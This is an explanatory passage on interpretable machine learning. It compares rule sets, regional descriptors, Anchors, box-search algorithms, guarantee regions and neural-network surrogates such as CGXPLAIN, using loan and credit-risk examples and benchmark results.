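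Röber and colleagues also compared their rules with SHAP, a widely used method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model of the same loans and looked at two rejected cases. Two weighted rules covered one case and a single rule covered the other. The features in these rules were among the four that SHAP ranked highest. The rules need no separate explanation step, which saves a lot of computation. But the SHAP scores explain a different model, and agreement on two cases is weak evidence that either explanation is right.

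The features in these rules include the amount of the last payment and the number of months since it. A lender knows these only after paying out the loan. The rules may help a lender monitor existing loans, but the lender could not use them to decide on a new application or to tell a rejected applicant what to change.

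## Finding one box around one case

A rule set fixes its boxes in advance, and each applicant then has to look for one that applies. Dandl and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start with a trained model and one case $x'$, and call the best box around it an *interpretable regional descriptor*. In terms of the three measures from the previous section, the search problem is

$$\max_B \;\text{coverage}(B) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{precision}(B) = 1, \;\; \text{locality}(B) = 1 .$$

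The model can be of any type, because the search needs only its predictions. It can also predict a number, in which case $Y'$ is the range of acceptable values. For example, if a bank rates a loan as moderate risk when the predicted chance of default is between 30% and 60%, then $Y' = [0.3, 0.6]$.

### What the width of a box reveals

A box is *maximal* if extending any side, or adding any category, would include a point whose prediction is outside $Y'$. Dandl and colleagues prove that a maximal box spans the full range of every feature the model doesn't use, since extending the box along such a feature doesn't change any prediction.

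A feature is *locally relevant* if changing it alone can move the prediction for $x'$ outside $Y'$. They also prove that a box with a precision of 1 never spans the full range of such a feature, because it would then contain the changed version of $x'$.

Neither theorem holds in reverse. If a maximal box is narrow along a feature, the model uses that feature somewhere, but changing it alone may not change the prediction for this case. If a box with a precision of 1 spans a feature's whole range, changing that feature alone never changes this prediction, but the model may still use the feature for other people.

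A third theorem reduces the search by showing that every solution lies inside the *largest local box*. This box is made up of the ranges over which each feature of $x'$ can vary, with the others fixed, before the prediction leaves $Y'$. In the loan data, the rule set accepts everyone with low debt or high income. For an applicant with high debt and high income, debt can change freely but income must stay high, so the largest local box is "income high", which already has a precision of 1.

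An applicant with low debt and high income would not be rejected if either feature changed alone. The largest local box is therefore the whole space, which includes the four rejected applicants with high debt and low income. The search can exclude them by shrinking the box to "debt low", which holds six applicants, or to "income high", which holds seven. It chooses "income high" because that box holds more applicants. The box then limits income even though income is not locally relevant for this applicant.

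The same thing happens in the credit example that Dandl and colleagues use. A 22-year-old woman applies for €4,000 to buy a car, and the bank rejects her because a model rates the loan as moderate risk. The box spans the full range for sex, savings and the purpose of the loan. For the other features, it has these limits:

| Feature | Customer | Box | Range if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
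| age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 (all) |
| job | skilled | skilled or highly skilled | all |
| housing | rents | rents | all |
| checking account | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate |
| amount (€) | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 |
| duration (months) | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 |

Any combination of values inside the box gets the same rating, so the bank can justify its decision with "even if" statements, also called *semi-factual explanations*. For example, even if the customer had moderate savings and a highly skilled job, the loan would still be a moderate risk. This is convincing only to someone who knows that savings and skills normally lower the risk. The bank can also reassure her that even if her checking balance fell to "little", her rating would not get worse.

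The last column shows that owning a home would not change the rating by itself, even though the box allows only rented housing. It could matter only together with other changes. Borrowing €2,500 instead of €4,000 wouldn't help by itself either. To plan how to get the loan, she would need, instead of the box, a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a specific set of changes that leads to a different prediction.

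Boxes can also help check a model for bias. If the box for a female customer excludes men, the model might be treating the sexes differently, but a box that includes both doesn't prove the model is fair.

### Four ways to search

The best-known method of this kind, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), predates regional descriptors. It looks for a short rule that the case satisfies and that almost guarantees its prediction. With high probability, the rule must have a precision of at least 95% over randomly altered versions of the case. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It compares candidate rules by querying the model on random cases that satisfy them, drawing more samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten most precise candidates at each length and returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that meet the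 threshold. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, which approximates the model near a case by a weighted sum of features, in a test on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations and then predicted the model's output for new cases, answering only when they were very confident. On the *adult* income data, after one explanation, students with an anchor were right on all the questions they answered, compared with 68% with LIME and 55% with no explanation. They also took less than half as long as with LIME. But they answered only 43% of the questions, compared with 89% with LIME, and after a second explanation LIME users were slightly more accurate on the questions they answered. An anchor's main advantage seems to be that readers can tell when it doesn't apply.

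Anchors can be very narrow. One man in the *adult* data had a 57% predicted chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features. Numerical features are also a problem, because an anchor either fixes a feature at its current value or leaves it free. Cutting the feature into bins beforehand gives intervals, but the search can't move their edges.

Dandl and colleagues therefore adapted three other methods:

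- The *maximum box* search of Eckstein, Hammer and colleagues, which allows no negative points in the box, now counts a point as positive if its prediction is in $Y'$. It starts with the largest local box, picks a negative point inside, and creates smaller boxes that exclude that point along one feature each. It discards any box that loses $x'$ or cannot hold more points than the best box so far.
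- *PRIM*, which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 to find regions with a high average outcome, also starts large. It repeatedly peels off a thin slice, here about 5% of the points for a numerical feature, choosing the slice whose removal raises precision most. Once no wrong predictions remain, it pastes slices back on where it can. The adapted version never peels off $x'$.
- *MAIRE*, by Sharma and colleagues (2021), starts with a tiny box around $x'$ and moves the edges outwards by gradient steps on a smooth approximation of coverage. The adapted version can include some categories of a feature without including all of them, and it returns the largest box it found with a precision of 1.

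All three evaluate a box at a finite set of points, so predictions between those points may be wrong. An optional post-processing step samples new points, removes parts of the box that turn out to be wrong, and extends the box where the new points allow it.

### The benchmark

Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods with Anchors on six datasets with 315 to 1,473 cases and 7 to 18 features. For each dataset, they explained five cases under four kinds of model: a single box taken from a decision tree, a linear or logistic model, a small neural network and a random forest. They ran each method on the training data and on a larger artificial sample from the largest local box, both with and without post-processing. They set Anchors' precision threshold to 1 and cut numerical features into 20 bins.

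Every box contained its case. Without post-processing, the maximum box search had the highest precision, followed by MAIRE. PRIM's boxes were the largest on average but also contained some wrong predictions. The adapted methods did better than Anchors overall, but none differed significantly from it in coverage of the training data. After correction for the number of tests, the three adapted methods also did not differ significantly from one another in precision on new points.

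The searches used the training data. The next table shows how often the boxes were maximal when judged on new points, and how many times each method queried the model.

| Method | Maximal boxes | After post-processing | Queries | After post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum box | 6% | 41% | 184 | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 18% | 39% | 184 | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 4% | 41% | 184 | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 16% | 40% | 26,402 | 94,448 |

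Post-processing improved coverage and precision for all four methods and narrowed the differences between them, so the choice of search method matters less when tens of thousands of queries are feasible. It also made the boxes less repeatable, because each run samples different points.

Even after post-processing, most boxes were not maximal. The theorem about unused features applies only to maximal boxes, so a narrow interval may mean only that the search stopped early. A bank that relied on such a box to tell a customer "the model takes your age into account" could be wrong.

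### Boxes with guarantees

The gaps between sampled points become a much bigger problem as the number of features grows. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, report that if one simply samples many points in a high-dimensional space and finds the maximum box, almost none of the box's volume is correct. Their boxes have a slightly different purpose, which Dandl and colleagues had suggested for regional descriptors. Each box marks a region where a simple local explanation, such as LIME's, must agree with the model on at least 99% of the volume, with 99% confidence.

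They prove that any method that reliably comes close to the largest box needs, in the worst case, a number of model queries on the order of

$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor}$$

for $D$ features. This is 252 for 10 features but about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore settles for a large box. It first finds an interval for each feature alone, then merges features into larger and larger groups, using the smaller boxes as limits for the next search. At each step it samples points, runs a version of the maximum box search, and tests the result on fresh random points. A single failure adds a new negative point and restarts the step. One test at the 99% level takes 459 points, all of which must agree, since $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. The algorithm makes later tests stricter to allow for their number.

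On a breast-cancer dataset, the boxes typically had about $10^{14}$ times the volume of those from a greedy method that pushes the sides outwards step by step, and finding them took about a seventh as many queries. With 30 features, that volume ratio corresponds to sides roughly three times as long. Havasi and colleagues also showed that the boxes can expose a misleading explanation. When an explanation wrongly gave an important feature a weight of zero, the box was much narrower along that feature than when the model did not use it.

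The guarantee covers 99% of the box's volume, but not necessarily 99% of the customers in it. If most customers with similar incomes also have similar debts, they occupy a small part of the box, and many of them could be in the 1% of volume where the explanation may fail.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for a cube centred on the case. Dennis Wei worked on both this paper and the 2018 column generation paper. The cube doubles in size while random queries find no point where the explanation fails, and shrinks when they find one. If the explanation fails on a fraction $F$ of the region being tested, $Q$ uniform queries miss every failure with a probability of at most $e^{-QF}$. With 1,000 queries and a failure rate of 1%, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. A cube is simpler to find than a box, but because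 its width is the same along every feature, it can't show which features matter.

Tree ensembles don't require sampling, because a forest's thresholds divide the space into finitely many cells, and every point in a cell gets the same prediction. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts with a minimal sufficient reason and widens its exact values into intervals, usually within seconds. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) finds the provably largest such box. In its example, a model predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, the plain sufficient reason is "age 65 and weight 85", which doesn't cover someone aged 66. The largest box covers ages 60 to 80 and weights from 80 to 150 kg.

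The algorithm alternates between two solvers. The first finds the largest box that earlier rounds have not ruled out, starting with the whole space. The second searches that box for a point whose prediction differs from the case's. If it finds one, every later box must exclude that point along some feature. Otherwise, the current box is the largest possible. The procedure resembles column generation, except that each round adds a constraint instead of a variable.

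Izza and colleagues tested random forests on 12 datasets. On half of them, the largest box covered on average at least twice as much of the space as an ordinary widened box. On a banknote dataset, coverage rose from 12% to 24%. With an integer-programming solver, every search for the largest box finished within the 15-minute limit and took 33 seconds on average, while finding an ordinary widened box took less than a second. These exact methods often become too slow for forests with many deep trees, so Ignatiev and Marques-Silva have since turned to rule ensembles, which have a simpler structure.

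Neural networks have no such cells, and their exact explanations are more limited. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) fixes some features at their exact values and lets the others vary only within a small distance of the case. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) made explanations of this general kind smaller and faster to compute on medium-sized and large networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tried wider intervals on a heart-attack model and found that some of the boxes shrank to lines or single points when viewed along two features at a time. More flexible shapes covered larger areas, but a simple list of intervals can't describe them.

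### How these boxes differ from a rule set's

Column generation for a classifier scores each box against the true labels, while a regional descriptor only has to match the model's predictions. If the model is wrong about a whole group of people, a descriptor that matches its predictions perfectly reproduces the mistake.

A regional descriptor must contain the case it explains, whether that case was approved or rejected. The boxes in a rule set contain only approved applicants, and they don't have to contain any particular one.

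Understanding a whole model through separate searches would also take many more boxes than a rule set contains. The loan rule set accepts ten applicants with two boxes, while separate searches for all fourteen applicants give three: "income high", "debt low", and "debt high AND income low" for the rejections. On real data, nearly every case could have its own box. For boosted trees on a dataset of released prisoners, Ribeiro and colleagues found that one anchor covered 4.8% of unseen cases on average, and ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible reached about half.

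An approval box and a rejection box can't overlap if both have a precision of exactly 1, because the model would have to both approve and reject anyone in the overlap. Such contradictions are possible when the threshold is 95% or the precision is estimated from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues consider them unlikely and suggest raising the threshold if one appears. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) requires that no past case contradict an explanation. Its explanation for one customer in the FICO data is that the model predicted high risk for all 700 people with a risk score below 63 and revolving debt above 73% of the limit. Without this requirement, an explanation that holds for one customer may fail for another, which could damage trust.

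Explanations that never contradict each other may still seem arbitrary. In the loan data, an applicant with low debt and high income gets the explanation "income high", while one with low debt and low income gets "debt low", which is true of both. A rule set would give both applicants the rule "debt low", which makes it easier for a lender to show that it treats similar people alike.

### A rule set that imitates a neural network

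A column-generated surrogate imitates a model everywhere instead of around one case. *CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) builds such surrogates for neural networks. The simpler version learns only from the network's predictions. The fuller version also uses the network's hidden layers. For each layer, it learns rules that predict where the simpler version's rule set disagrees with the network, translates them into conditions on the input features, and keeps only those that improve the match.

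*Fidelity* is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the network agree. The next table compares the fuller version with ECLAIRE, an earlier method that extracts rules from hidden layers using decision trees. The two *Metabric* datasets are about breast cancer, and *XOR* is artificial.

| Dataset | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rules | ECLAIRE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4% | 96.7% | 3.6 | 87 |
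| magic | 91.5% | 84.4% | 7.4 | 392 |
| Metabric-ER | 94.7% | 92.4% | 5.9 | 48 |
| Metabric-Hist | 89.6% | 90.2% | 6.8 | 30 |
| FICO | 92.4% | 71.4% | 5.1 | 161 |

Hemker and colleagues report cutting the total number of conditions by more than 80%. This holds on four of the datasets, but the reduction on Metabric-Hist is 57%. ECLAIRE's fidelity was the same on Metabric-ER and slightly lower on XOR and Metabric-Hist. On *magic* it was four points lower, even though ECLAIRE used more than fifty times as many rules.

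The choice of training labels affects both accuracy and agreement with the network. On *magic*, a column generation rule set trained on the true labels agreed with the network on 85.7% of cases and was right on 82.7%. The simpler surrogate agreed with the network more often (90.4%) but was right less often (80.6%), since a good imitation also copies the network's mistakes.

With the same data and network, the surrogate's rules stayed the same when the random seed of the explanation method changed, whereas ECLAIRE's rules differed between seeds. This is a much easier test of stability than retraining on resampled data, where column generation for weighted rules kept only about a third of its rules.

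Fidelity is an average, so high fidelity doesn't make the rules reliable for an individual customer. On the FICO data, fidelity is 92.4%, which means the rule set and the network disagree on about one customer in 13. For those customers, the rules give reasons for a decision the network didn't make. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If 5% of customers are self-employed, a surrogate could disagree with the network about all of them and still have a fidelity of 95%. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that simple imitations lead users to wrong conclusions, especially since it isn't clear where the imitation is faithful.

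Agreement on a customer's prediction is not enough either, because the network may give different answers elsewhere in the rule's box. Hemker and colleagues point out that when features are related, a surrogate may use different features from the network. Suppose the network uses income, the surrogate uses savings, and everyone in the data with high savings also has a high income. Fidelity could be 100%, yet a rejected customer who saved more without earning more would be rejected again. Their rule sets' feature rankings were closer than ECLAIRE's to the rankings SHAP and LIME gave for the network. This suggests that their rule sets have this problem less often, but the result is also an average, so it may not hold for a particular customer's rule.

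Before giving a customer a surrogate's rule, a lender can check it by sampling points throughout the rule's box, including combinations that are rare in the data, and comparing the network's prediction for each point with its prediction for the customer. If any differ, the lender can shrink the box around the customer until the predictions agree, using the global rule as the starting point for a local search.
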